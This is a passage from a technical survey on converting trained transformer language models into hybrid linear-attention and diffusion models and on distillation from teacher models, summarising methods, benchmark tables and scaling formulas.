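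Most of the newer work keeps a few attention layers. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu et al., 2025) froze the weights that process each token on its own and searched for the best replacement for attention. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) kept the attention layers that most reduced the KL divergence. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai et al., 2026) developed a conversion method called HALO and a hybrid design called HypeNet. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak et al., 2026) introduced OPAL, the most recent method.

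In the table, "retrieval" means finding a fact planted in a long text, and RULER is a broader set of long-text tests. All scores are percentages, and the student's score comes first. An asterisk marks a share estimated from the size of the original training runs.

| Conversion | Model size (weights) | Attention layers kept | Tokens used | Share of original training | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
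| MOHAWK, 2024 (history) | 1.5 billion | None | 3 billion | Under 1% of a typical run | MMLU 24 against 42 (chance is 25) |
| LoLCATs, 2024 (history) | 8 billion | None | 40 million | Under 0.001%* | MMLU 24 against 67 |
| RADLADS, 2025 | 7–72 billion | None | 350–700 million | Under 0.005% | At 7 billion: MMLU 68 against 72, school maths 61 against 86, RULER at 16,000 tokens 17 against 70 |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2025 | 2 billion | A few | 400 billion | Under 3%* | Little on short tests; retrieval 0 at 128,000 tokens |
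| KL-guided selection, 2025 | 1.5–7 billion | 25% | 6–25 billion | Under 0.2%* | RULER 86 against 94 at 7 billion, 54 against 87 at 1.5 billion |
| HALO/HypeNet, 2026 | 2–9 billion | 25% | 2.3 billion | Under 0.01% | At 2 billion: commonsense 56 against 59, retrieval at 32,000 tokens 94 against 100 |
| Apple, 2026 | 1 billion | None | 10 billion | About 3% | Lambada 33 against 42 |
| OPAL, 2026 | 4 and 7 billion | 25% | 3 billion | About 0.01%* | 7–17% of the teacher's maths score |

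The rows have different teachers and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The token counts also depend on what is included. Li and colleagues say that choosing the layers took 5 to 6 billion tokens, while Chen and colleagues put the whole method at 25 billion. Counting a full 700-million-token run for each of the model's 36 layers gives roughly the higher figure.

Jet-Nemotron is the weakest evidence of inheritance in the table. Its student trained on 400 billion tokens, more than Pythia's entire original training used, so it could have learned a good deal from the data. RADLADS is much stronger evidence because it used only 700 million tokens of web text. A model cannot learn most of what MMLU tests from that little data, so the knowledge must have come from the teacher.

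Newer methods have also reduced the number of tokens conversion needs, in ways the table does not show. Copying attention weights leaves some of the new layer's settings undefined, such as how fast its memory fades, and much of the training can go toward correcting bad starting values. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) estimates those settings from the teacher's attention patterns and reaches the same quality as a naive conversion with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens. Jet-Nemotron's method used 50 billion tokens to search for the best attention layers to keep. Ten months later, *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) reported strong retrieval in smaller models after a search that used 20 million tokens.

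### Why a few attention layers restore recall

The fixed-size memory explains the loss. Suppose a linear attention layer has stored many tokens and now needs the value $v_j$ that belongs to key $k_j$. A query that matches the key perfectly returns

$$\phi(k_j)^\top S_t = \|\phi(k_j)\|^2\, v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} \big(\phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(k_i)\big)\, v_i$$

The first term is the answer, and the sum is interference from everything else in memory. The interference vanishes only if the other keys are at right angles to $\phi(k_j)$, and a list of $m$ numbers allows at most $m$ directions all at right angles to one another. If a text has many more than $m$ tokens, some of them blur together. Newer designs let old entries fade or overwrite them, which reduces the interference but deletes information that a later question might need. Softmax attention stores every key and value separately, so it can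 still find the exact one.

Many tests don't detect this problem. Li and colleagues built a model whose attention could look back only 16 tokens, and it still did well on commonsense questions. When they varied the number of full attention layers, commonsense scores hardly changed, while RULER scores rose with each one they kept. Early claims that linear students matched their teachers were often based on short tests of this kind, so they are weak evidence about recall.

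A few attention layers are enough because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a shared running representation. If one layer retrieves the right detail, every later layer can use it. Gu and colleagues found that only two or three layers in a model with 1.5 billion weights were crucial for retrieval, and that these were not necessarily the layers that mattered most for MMLU.

The choice of which attention layers to keep therefore matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues replaced attention in one layer at a time, then kept it in the layers where removing it hurt recall most relative to commonsense reasoning. They compared this method with simpler ways of choosing layers, using the same 1.7-billion-weight teacher.

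| Attention layers kept | Commonsense | Retrieval, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the teacher) | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 38.6 |
| A quarter, chosen by the recall test | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| A quarter, evenly spaced | 54.0 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| A quarter, all in the second half | 55.8 | 42.5 | 50.5 | 39.2 |
| None | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

At 8,000 tokens, keeping a quarter of the attention layers in the wrong places worked worse than keeping none. At 128,000 tokens, the best hybrid did twice as well as its teacher, partly because of a change in how the model marks each token's position. Transformers build position into their queries and keys, which works badly on texts much longer than those in training. Chen and colleagues removed the position marks from the remaining attention layers and put them in the new layers. When they left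 the marks in the attention layers, retrieval at 128,000 tokens fell to 19.7%. So a converted model can gain an ability that the original lacked, if the new design is better suited to that ability.

In a hybrid, the stored keys and values still grow with the length of the text, though keeping only 9 of 36 attention layers, as in OPAL, cuts them to a quarter of their original size. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces them further by choosing which heads to keep within each layer. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries, and only a few of them do most of the retrieval. *HydraHead* keeps full attention only in those few. With seven linear heads for each attention head, it matched a hybrid with three linear layers for each attention layer.

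The best choice of layers to replace also depends on the task. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear replacements on about 100 million tokens with a single GPU, then swapped them in one by one for as long as performance on a chosen task held up. The resulting models matched or beat the originals in 132 of 162 combinations of model, task and layer type. However, the best versions usually replaced only a handful of the 28 or 32 layers, and often just one for coding. With this little training, converting a model for a single task is much easier than converting it for general use.

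### Errors that build up in long answers

Even hybrids with good retrieval had trouble with long chains of reasoning, where a more efficient layer would save the most. Raje and colleagues found that earlier converted models could drift into repetition or unrelated text. They attribute this to training on text written by people or the teacher model. When the student generates its own text, it eventually makes a mistake. The mistake becomes part of the text it continues from and enters the compressed memory, which affects every later prediction. The student was not trained to recover from such a state.

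To address this, they train the student on text it generates itself, while the original transformer scores every token. The passages start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000. This stage used 2 billion of the conversion's 3 billion tokens.

The two students matched their teachers on retrieval at every length up to 32,000 tokens and averaged 67.6% and 72.2% on mathematical reasoning, compared with 21.6% for the strongest earlier conversion. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, they scored 92% and 93.8%, against 96.4% and 97% for the teachers. The earlier failures on long reasoning therefore came mostly from the training method, and fixing them did not require more attention layers. Nobody has yet shown the same for a model with no attention layers, or for one of the largest LLMs.

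### How much of the teacher survives

All these students keep most of the teacher's network, including the layers that process each token on its own. Goldstein and colleagues think those layers and the embeddings hold most of the knowledge. When they started the new layers' main weights from random values instead of copying them from the old attention, the student was consistently worse but still "surprisingly reasonable". If they are right, conversion replaces the part of the network that moves information between tokens and keeps the part that stores knowledge. The two parts are not fully separable, because freezing the per-token layers during the main training stage made the students much worse.

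The student can also inherit its teacher's attention patterns. Goldstein and colleagues converted a model to Softpick, a variant of attention meant to prevent attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention without being important. The student matched its teacher's scores but still had the sinks. The team also suspects that features the teacher lacked are of little use in such a short conversion, because the student gets too little training to learn to use them.

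This weakens one argument for testing designs by conversion. Gu and colleagues argue that a design that fails when built into a trained model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining, so laboratories can discard bad ideas without paying for a full run. That is plausible for small changes to attention, but a design that needs a quite different internal organisation might fail the test and still do well when trained from scratch. Laboratories that relied on the test would therefore favour close successors to the transformer. Several companies now train hybrids from scratch, and Chen and colleagues note that converted hybrids usually do worse than these. A conversion can therefore understate how well a new design could perform, and its full strength would become clear only after a full training run.

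A converted model may also lose its safety training. Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion, which uses ordinary web text, may weaken the instruction-following and alignment added in post-training, a problem they say is common among methods for making hybrids. OPAL's results show that a different training method can recover reasoning, but they don't show that it also preserves a model's refusals.

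Close successors can therefore inherit most of a transformer's ability. Anyone with a public model and a few thousand dollars can transfer it to a new kind of layer within days, which favours a gradual change spread over many laboratories. The experiments are much weaker evidence about distant successors, because the student models still predict the next token (converting a transformer to a diffusion model changes that too) and their new layers do the same job as the old ones, with parts that correspond almost one to one.

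Inheritance is much weaker when the student has to start from random weights. In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba-style image classifiers this way, using small temporary networks to push their $B$ and $C$ towards the keys and queries of a transformer teacher. With 1% of the training images, the smaller student classified 27.8% of test images correctly, compared with 20.4% when it learned only from the teacher's outputs and 11.2% without a teacher. With 20% of the images, the figures were 49.4%, 42.7% and 41.5%. Even with this help, the student had to learn most of the task from data, and the method still relied on the match between Mamba's parts and those of attention.

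## Experiments that change how a trained model generates text

A transformer with new layers in place of attention still predicts the next token, but a diffusion model fills in hidden tokens, often several at once. Diffusion models trained from scratch need several times as much compute as ordinary LLMs to perform as well, but the best of those converted from a trained LLM come close to the original's performance after less than a tenth as much training.

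### Writing in order and filling in blanks

Almost every LLM is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token after another. The probability it gives to a text $x$ is a product in which each token depends only on those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the network, and the model cannot go back and change a token.

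Masked diffusion works more like a cloze test. For each training passage, the training program picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The network then has to recover the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where dividing by $t$ makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when $t$ is small. To write, the model starts with a fully hidden passage, predicts every position at once, keeps its most confident predictions and repeats the process for the rest.

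When a model predicts several tokens in the same pass, it chooses each one without accounting for the others. It might complete "The capital of ___ is ___" with "France" and "Rome", since each is plausible on its own. Developers therefore set a probability threshold for keeping a token. In LLaDA2.0, for example, the threshold is normally 95%.

Most large diffusion models also divide the text into blocks, generating the blocks from left to right and using diffusion within each one. This is ordinary autoregressive generation if each block is one token long, and full diffusion if a single block covers the whole text.

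Converting an LLM to diffusion is a bigger change than replacing one of its layers. A replacement for attention can be trained to copy the old layer's output, because both do the same job on the same text. But an autoregressive network has never used the tokens that come after a given position, and once attention includes them, every layer receives different input. The network is also trained to predict the following token at each position, whereas a diffusion model normally predicts the token at that position. Bie and colleagues found another problem with the symbol that marks a hidden token. Its weights had decayed towards zero because it never appeared in the original models' training, and they had to add random noise in the first steps to keep training stable.

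Still, both kinds of model can use the same network, so all the weights can be carried over. Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) proved in *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge* that a converted network can reproduce its parent exactly if it ignores hidden tokens and fills in one position at a time from the left. The conversion itself therefore loses nothing, but it is difficult to keep the parent's abilities while the network learns to generate text differently.

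### LLaDA2.0

Bie and colleagues made the switch gradually with two autoregressive models, of 16 billion and 100 billion weights. They widened the blocks from one token to 4, 32, 64 and then 4,096, with a moderate amount of training at each size. At 4,096 tokens a whole training passage is one block, and the team did its large-scale diffusion training at that size. They then shrank the blocks in steps to 32 tokens. Small blocks make the model faster to use because it can store and reuse its work on finished blocks.

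The table compares the finished models with the post-trained versions of the autoregressive models they came from. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, ZebraLogic of logic puzzles, AIME of competition mathematics and HumanEval of short programming tasks.

| Test | 100B original | 100B converted | 16B original | 16B converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 47 tests | 72.15 | 73.18 | 65.77 | 64.34 |
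| GPQA | 67.12 | 61.98 | 56.80 | 47.98 |
| ZebraLogic | 87.60 | 82.30 | 79.85 | 64.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.89 | 60.00 | 47.66 | 36.67 |
| HumanEval | 85.98 | 94.51 | 85.98 | 86.59 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the converted models do considerably worse on difficult questions. The losses are smaller in the larger model. On ZebraLogic, for instance, it loses 5 points, while the smaller one loses nearly 16. If that pattern continued at larger sizes, the biggest LLMs would be the easiest to convert, but two sizes are not enough to establish it.

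It is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from diffusion, because the converted models also had different post-training from the originals. After the conversion, the team used its own data to train the models to follow instructions, then trained them on 1.5 million pairs of better and worse answers. The 8.5-point gain on HumanEval could come from better programming examples, and the loss on GPQA could come from weaker science material.

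Dream 7B, an earlier conversion, shows how large this effect can be. Before post-training, it scored 57.9 on HumanEval and its parent, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 56.7. Dream then learned from 1.8 million worked examples, while Qwen's post-training also included reinforcement learning. Afterwards, Dream scored 55.5 and Qwen scored 84.8.

### Converted and trained from scratch

Models that have had no post-training make a cleaner comparison. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the converted model on about 0.6 trillion tokens, 3% of the 18 trillion used to train its parent, Qwen2.5. They compared it with Qwen2.5 and with LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that another team had trained from random weights.

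| | Qwen2.5 7B (original) | Dream 7B (converted) | LLaDA 8B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 0.6 trillion more | 2.3 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.9 |
| School maths | 78.9 | 77.2 | 70.9 |
| HumanEval | 56.7 | 57.9 | 32.9 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 79.0 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Sudoku | 21.0 | 81.0 | 46.0 |

Dream is close to its parent on most of these tests and ahead of LLaDA on all of them, with about a quarter of LLaDA's diffusion training. The two diffusion models used different data and methods, so inherited weights may not explain the whole lead. In a smaller test, Ye and colleagues trained two diffusion models with a billion weights each, one starting from an LLM and the other from random values. The switch to two-way attention disrupted the inherited model, so its error was high at first, but that error stayed below the other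 model's throughout 200 billion tokens of training. If the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was too high, training quickly wiped out what the LLM had learned.

In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 Medium into a diffusion model that reached a perplexity below 50 in about 8,000 training steps. A diffusion model trained from scratch needed about 350,000, although it was also smaller. The team kept one-way attention for the prompt and used two-way attention only for the text being generated, which reduced the final perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7.

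That figure is comparable to GPT-2 Medium's own perplexity of 28.9 on the same text. But when Yao and colleagues gave the original model the same extra training, without diffusion, its perplexity fell to 18.9. A converted model can therefore match the original and still be well behind what the original would have achieved with that training. The gap between the converted and further-trained models narrowed with size, from 14.1 points for the smallest model to 2.0 for one with 783 million weights.

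### Keeping the parent as a guide

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to stop a model from forgetting while it learns to write by diffusion. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, kept a frozen copy of the parent next to the student. The parent reads the complete text and the student reads the same text with tokens hidden. A second term in the loss penalises the student when its internal states point in a different direction from the parent's:

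$$L = L_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average over layers and positions of } \big(1 - \cos(h_{\text{student}}, h_{\text{parent}})\big)$$

With $\lambda$ set to 10, a model with 1.7 billion weights solved 40.5% of the HumanEval tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 31.1% without the second term. A smaller model scored 22.6% with $\lambda$ at 1, 31.0% at 10 and 29.3% at 20. The parent's guidance helps the student, but too much of it interferes with learning diffusion.

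Peng and colleagues also found that 0.8 billion tokens of training text worked better than 50 billion, and they conclude that conversion needs little data. But the student was trained for the same number of steps in both cases, with the smaller set repeated many times, so the result does not show that conversion needs little compute.

Nvidia went further and kept the parent model in the finished system. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (Reda, Kamalu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a model with 30 billion weights. One copy stays frozen and reads the prompt and the finished blocks. The other learns to fill in the next block, and each of its attention layers can use what the matching layer of the frozen copy has stored. After training on about 2.1 trillion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for the parent, the pair kept 98.7% of the parent's quality and generated text 2.42 times as fast.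 It needs more memory because both copies have to be loaded.

Lu and colleagues compared this two-copy design with retraining a single copy, which they call in-place conversion. They started both versions from the same 30-billion-weight parent and trained the same set of weights on the same 1 billion tokens, a tiny amount by the field's standards. HumanEval again allows ten attempts.

| Test | Parent | Two copies, one frozen | Single copy |
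|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.4 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| School maths | 87.2 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| HumanEval | 89.2 | 71.6 | 6.2 |

The single copy kept most of its parent's knowledge, but it could hardly write a program. Across several such conversions, Lu and colleagues found that performance fell as the required answer got longer. Tests with one-word answers do not detect this damage, much as they do not detect the loss of recall in models without attention.

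The two versions also differed in their loss and block sizes, so the frozen copy may not account for all of the improvement. In another test, the team trained both copies instead of freezing one. The HumanEval score hardly changed, at 63.8 against 64.0, but the MMLU-Pro score fell from 54.2 to 40.8. Freezing one copy seems to protect knowledge, though part of the fall may come from training twice as many weights with settings chosen for the smaller number. It is still unclear why two copies generate so much better text than one.

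More training may also repair the damage. Radical Numerics' RND1, a single-copy conversion of the same parent, used 500 billion tokens and scored 90.6 on HumanEval, slightly above the parent. But its performance depends on how it picks tokens. With one attempt per task, it solved 67.1% when it sampled at random from its probabilities and 14.6% when it always took the most likely token. The parent's scores differed by less than three points between the two methods. Whether a converted model matches its parent can therefore depend on a setting that makes little difference to an ordinary LLM.

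*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to generate text both autoregressively and by diffusion. Its loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.3 times the diffusion loss. When the model being converted had a trillion more tokens of ordinary next-token training, the resulting diffusion model scored 5.7 points higher on code and maths. Keeping the next-token loss during conversion added another 7.5 points. Adding the diffusion loss did not lower the network's average score in autoregressive mode, which was 72.6 with it and 72.5 without it after equal amounts of training.

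This contradicts a result from the other Nvidia team. When Reda and colleagues made their two copies share weights, accuracy fell by 21% to 28% in both modes, compared with 6% to 11% for separate copies at the same early stage of training. The two projects used different parent models, data and attention rules, and neither shows which of these differences matters. Some of the loss may not come from diffusion, because continuing ordinary training on the same data lowered the parent's accuracy by 8% to 18%.

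If sharing works, one model could run both the old paradigm and the new one. Fu and colleagues use diffusion to draft several tokens and the autoregressive mode to check them. Their 8-billion-weight model produces six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B at comparable accuracy. Users of such a hybrid might not notice a change of paradigm, since developers could shift work from one mode to the other gradually.

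A crude conversion to diffusion now takes very little compute. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) froze four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each and trained only small added modules. Each conversion took at most 102.4 million tokens and four hours on one rented GPU. All four models could then write by diffusion and kept much of their knowledge, but a gap in quality remained.

### What starting from scratch costs

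According to a widely quoted 2025 estimate, a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach the same performance. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate.

A compute multiple comes from comparing two curves. For each kind of model, the team chose five compute budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of seven to ten sizes. A small model can see many tokens for the money and a large one only a few, so the best size lies somewhere in between. Its loss is the best that the budget can buy. The five best losses for ordinary autoregressive models lie close to the curve

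$$L_{\text{AR}}(C) = 40.95\, C^{-0.0618}$$

where $C$ is compute in FLOP. One of the newer diffusion designs, with blocks of 32 tokens, has the curve $47.79\, C^{-0.0624}$. At $10^{20}$ FLOP its loss is 2.70. To find what an autoregressive model would need for the same loss, solve the first equation for $C$:

$$C = \left(\frac{40.95}{2.70}\right)^{1/0.0618} \approx 1.28 \times 10^{19}$$

The diffusion model used $10^{20}$, so the compute multiple is $10^{20} / (1.28 \times 10^{19}) \approx 7.8$.

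| Diffusion model and measure | Compute multiple |
|---|---|
| Whole passage at once, old measure | 17.8 |
| The same models, exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, separate reading and writing parts | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16, separate parts | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, separate parts | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, separate parts | 3.0 |

The first reduction in the gap comes only from changing how it is measured. The old method averaged the loss over random orders of filling in the tokens, but in practice diffusion models start with the tokens they predict with the most confidence. Scoring the models in that order gives an exact likelihood and a smaller gap. Using separate parts of the model to read finished text and write new text then helps, perhaps for much the same reason as the two copies in Nvidia's design.

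Smaller blocks reduce the multiple further, but they also make the model more like an LLM, until at a block size of one it is an LLM, with a multiple of 1. A model with blocks of four can write at most four tokens per pass, so it gives up much of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. The multiple of 3.0 is therefore low partly because the model is closer to an LLM, and the multiples for blocks of 8 to 32 are better estimates for a useful diffusion model.

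All the runs were small: GPT-4 took about 200,000 times as much compute as the largest budget used for these curves. In a check at three times the largest budget, the gap between the two kinds of model was almost exactly as predicted. That is reassuring, but it tests only a short extrapolation. Wang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and used the same learning rate throughout.

### Behind when trained alone, level when converted

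If these multiples held at the scale of Olmo 3, which cost about $2.75 million to train, an equally good diffusion model with blocks of 8 to 32 tokens would cost about $13 million to $21 million to train from scratch. Converting Olmo 3 with 3% as much training as it originally received, the share that Dream used, would add roughly $80,000 and produce a model somewhat worse than the original. A laboratory that already has the LLM would therefore have little reason to train a diffusion model from scratch.

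A laboratory with a good LLM could convert it into a diffusion model that is nearly as capable in one modest training run, so somebody who looked only at diffusion models trained from scratch would wrongly conclude that diffusion was far behind. The change could be quick, but the step in capability would be small because the first converted model would perform about as well as the original LLM. Laboratories could then improve diffusion models further by converting later LLMs.

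The same approach extends to forms of diffusion that are even less efficient to train from scratch. Wang and colleagues cite multiples of 23 for uniform-noise diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, and 20 for continuous diffusion, which works on lists of numbers and turns them into tokens only at the end. In *Unifusion*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 directly to uniform-noise diffusion, which lets the model change any token at any time. This worked about as well as using masked diffusion as an intermediate stage. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps---or One* (2026) describes PlaidQ, a continuous model that reuses an LLM's network and output layer. These are all still close successors, since they use a transformer or something like it and learn from text by correcting errors in their predictions.

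### Does a converted model inherit its parent's ceiling?

A converted model that shared its parent's limits would continue the old trend. One with higher limits could start level and then pull away.

The Sudoku scores are the best evidence that inherited weights do not impose a fixed ceiling. Dream solved 81% of the puzzles, while its parent, Qwen, solved 21%. In Sudoku, a later cell can rule out a number in an earlier one, which is awkward for a model that has to write from left to right. LLaDA, which inherited no weights, also beat Qwen, so the advantage probably comes from diffusion. Dream kept that advantage despite inheriting Qwen's weights, and its much higher score than LLaDA's suggests that inheritance may have helped. But Sudoku is a narrow test that suits diffusion unusually well.

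Some of the parent model's behavior does survive. Reda and colleagues found that their model usually filled in the earlier positions of a block first, though it could use any order. They suspect it inherited this from its autoregressive parent, whose Mamba layers still run in one direction. A model that keeps writing from left to right makes less use of the flexible ordering that could let it do better than an LLM.

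The scaling curves also don't suggest that diffusion has a much higher ceiling in ordinary text prediction. The exponents in the worked example, 0.0618 and 0.0624, are so close that the gap would hardly shrink with more compute. The curve for whole-passage diffusion is a little steeper, but it would cross the autoregressive curve only at around $10^{36}$ or $10^{37}$ FLOP, far beyond any realistic training run. Diffusion may do better when fresh text runs out, so developers who are short of it would have the most to gain. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook autoregressive ones after both had trained on the same limited data many times.

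The direct test is to train a converted model and a from-scratch model long enough to see whether the from-scratch model ever overtakes the converted one. In Ye and colleagues' comparison of billion-weight models, it had not done so after 200 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. A much longer run might turn out differently, but it would cost several times as much as training an LLM of the same quality, and a laboratory with a cheap conversion that works has little reason to pay for it. If models trained from scratch can eventually become better than converted ones, that advantage could go unnoticed for years and then appear as a sudden improvement.

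## Experiments on learning from another model's outputs

Unlike converted models, a successor with a new learning algorithm could not start from an LLM's weights, but it could still train on what LLMs write or on the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. In experiments, the main benefit is that a student model trained this way learns faster at first. This advantage shrinks with more training, and the student's final performance depends mainly on its own capacity and data. Nearly all the students were ordinary LLMs, so the results are weaker evidence about a successor that differs greatly from LLMs.

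### When a teacher is worth having

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured how much a teacher model helps a student model. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, not from the token that actually came next. From 697 distillation runs and 73 ordinary training runs, they fitted two formulas that match the results to within about 1%.

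Both formulas predict loss, the average error in predicting the next token of human text. (Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.) A model with $N$ weights that trains in the ordinary way on $D$ tokens reaches a loss of

$$\tilde L_S = 1.220 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

The 1.220 is the estimated error that no model could remove, and the rest shrinks as the model and the data grow. If the student learns from a teacher whose own loss is $L_T$, the student's loss is

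$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

where the remaining letters are fitted constants. The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or more training makes the penalty smaller. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the penalty, because its predictions are harder to copy.

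With the published constants, the formulas give these losses for a student with 1 billion weights.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 20 billion tokens | Student's loss after 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.27 |

After 20 billion tokens, every teacher in the table helps. With the teacher at 2.0, the student reaches a loss it would need nearly 60 billion tokens to reach alone. After 500 billion tokens, the same teacher improves the loss by only about 0.01, and the other three make the student worse than it would be alone. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the teachers Apple trained, so the point at which a better teacher starts to do harm is uncertain.

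Busbridge and colleagues conclude that, with enough data or compute, distillation cannot produce a better model than ordinary training. Larger students need more data or compute before ordinary training catches up. If a laboratory has to train a teacher for a single student, it would do at least as well to use all the compute on the student. The builders of a successor to LLMs would be in a better position, because they could use existing LLMs as teachers.

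Developers would still have to run the teacher. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the total per token is proportional to $3N_S + N_T$, where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher. Training a 1-billion-weight student with a 30-billion-weight teacher takes about 11 times as much computation per token as training the student alone. Developers can avoid rerunning the teacher for later students by storing its probabilities. Otherwise, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a larger teacher uses compute that could have gone into more training for the student.

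### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Researchers call the harm done by an overly strong teacher the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which teacher and student both approximate a curve by adding up building blocks, with a limit on the total size of the sum. While the teacher has fewer blocks than the student, giving it more improves both models. Once the teacher has more blocks than the student, it uses part of its limited total on blocks the student lacks. The student can copy only the rest, a scaled-down version of the right answer, so its error rises.

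Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained 24 teachers, covering four sizes and six amounts of training text, and used each to help train a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. Their students learned from the real next token as well as the teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

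For each teacher, they tried six values of $\alpha$ and kept the best. The table shows the percentage change in the student's average score on 15 tests, compared with training on text alone.

| Teacher's size (weights) | Teacher trained on 10 billion tokens | 30 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −0.5 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
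| 3.8 billion | −0.8 | +2.6 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
| 8.0 billion | +0.9 | +4.3 | +3.2 | +2.8 |

The largest teacher was most useful after training on only 30 billion tokens. After 300 billion, it helped less than a teacher of the student's own size. The differences are small, and the tests are noisy. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so even a 4.3% relative gain is less than two percentage points.

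The law from Busbridge and colleagues at Apple implies that only a teacher's loss matters, not its size. Lu and Liu found the same when they tested students on text like their training data. But on other kinds of text and on the 15 tests, a smaller teacher could produce a better student than a larger teacher with a lower loss. The Apple law is based on loss alone, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the best LLM available may not be the best teacher for a successor, especially if the two systems work very differently.

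The training method also matters. In on-policy distillation, which OPAL used to repair long answers, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. *SOD* (2026) trained small models to act as agents that use tools. Under the standard on-policy method, a student with 0.6 billion weights was less accurate with a 14-billion-weight teacher than with a 4-billion-weight one. When *SOD* adjusted the weighting at each step so that unreliable guidance counted for less, the larger teacher became the better one. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) also compared teachers of about these sizes, and both gave a 1.7-billion-weight student broadly similar gains. Better methods can therefore reduce the capacity gap, but small students may still be unable to use much of a large teacher's knowledge.

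### Weak teachers and stronger students

Once a successor becomes better than LLMs, any LLM that teaches it will be weaker than its student. *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) dealt with an early version of this problem by training large models with help from small ones. Its method lowers the teacher's share of the loss during training, because the large model is expected to overtake its teacher and then need to learn more on its own.

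*A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues at Google, 2024) explains why a weak teacher can help. The teacher's probabilities are a less noisy training signal than the single next token in a real text, but they also contain the teacher's mistakes. Neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first, and a small teacher has already learned most of those correctly. The researchers therefore used the teacher only in the early part of training and plain text for the rest. A student with 2.8 billion weights, helped by a teacher with 1.5 billion, outperformed a model of the same size trained without a teacher on a wide range of tests, with less than 70% as many training steps and about 28% less training time.

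Lu and Liu's results include many weak teachers. The 0.7-billion-weight teacher that had seen 30 billion tokens averaged 37.8% on the 15 tests, while the student scored 40.1% alone and slightly more with the teacher's help. Since the student would have passed this teacher anyway, passing it is no evidence that the teacher helped. The more useful comparison is with the level the student would have reached alone. The student was above that level after 50 billion tokens, but this doesn't show whether the improvement was permanent or only a head start. The Apple formulas suggest a head start, at least in loss.

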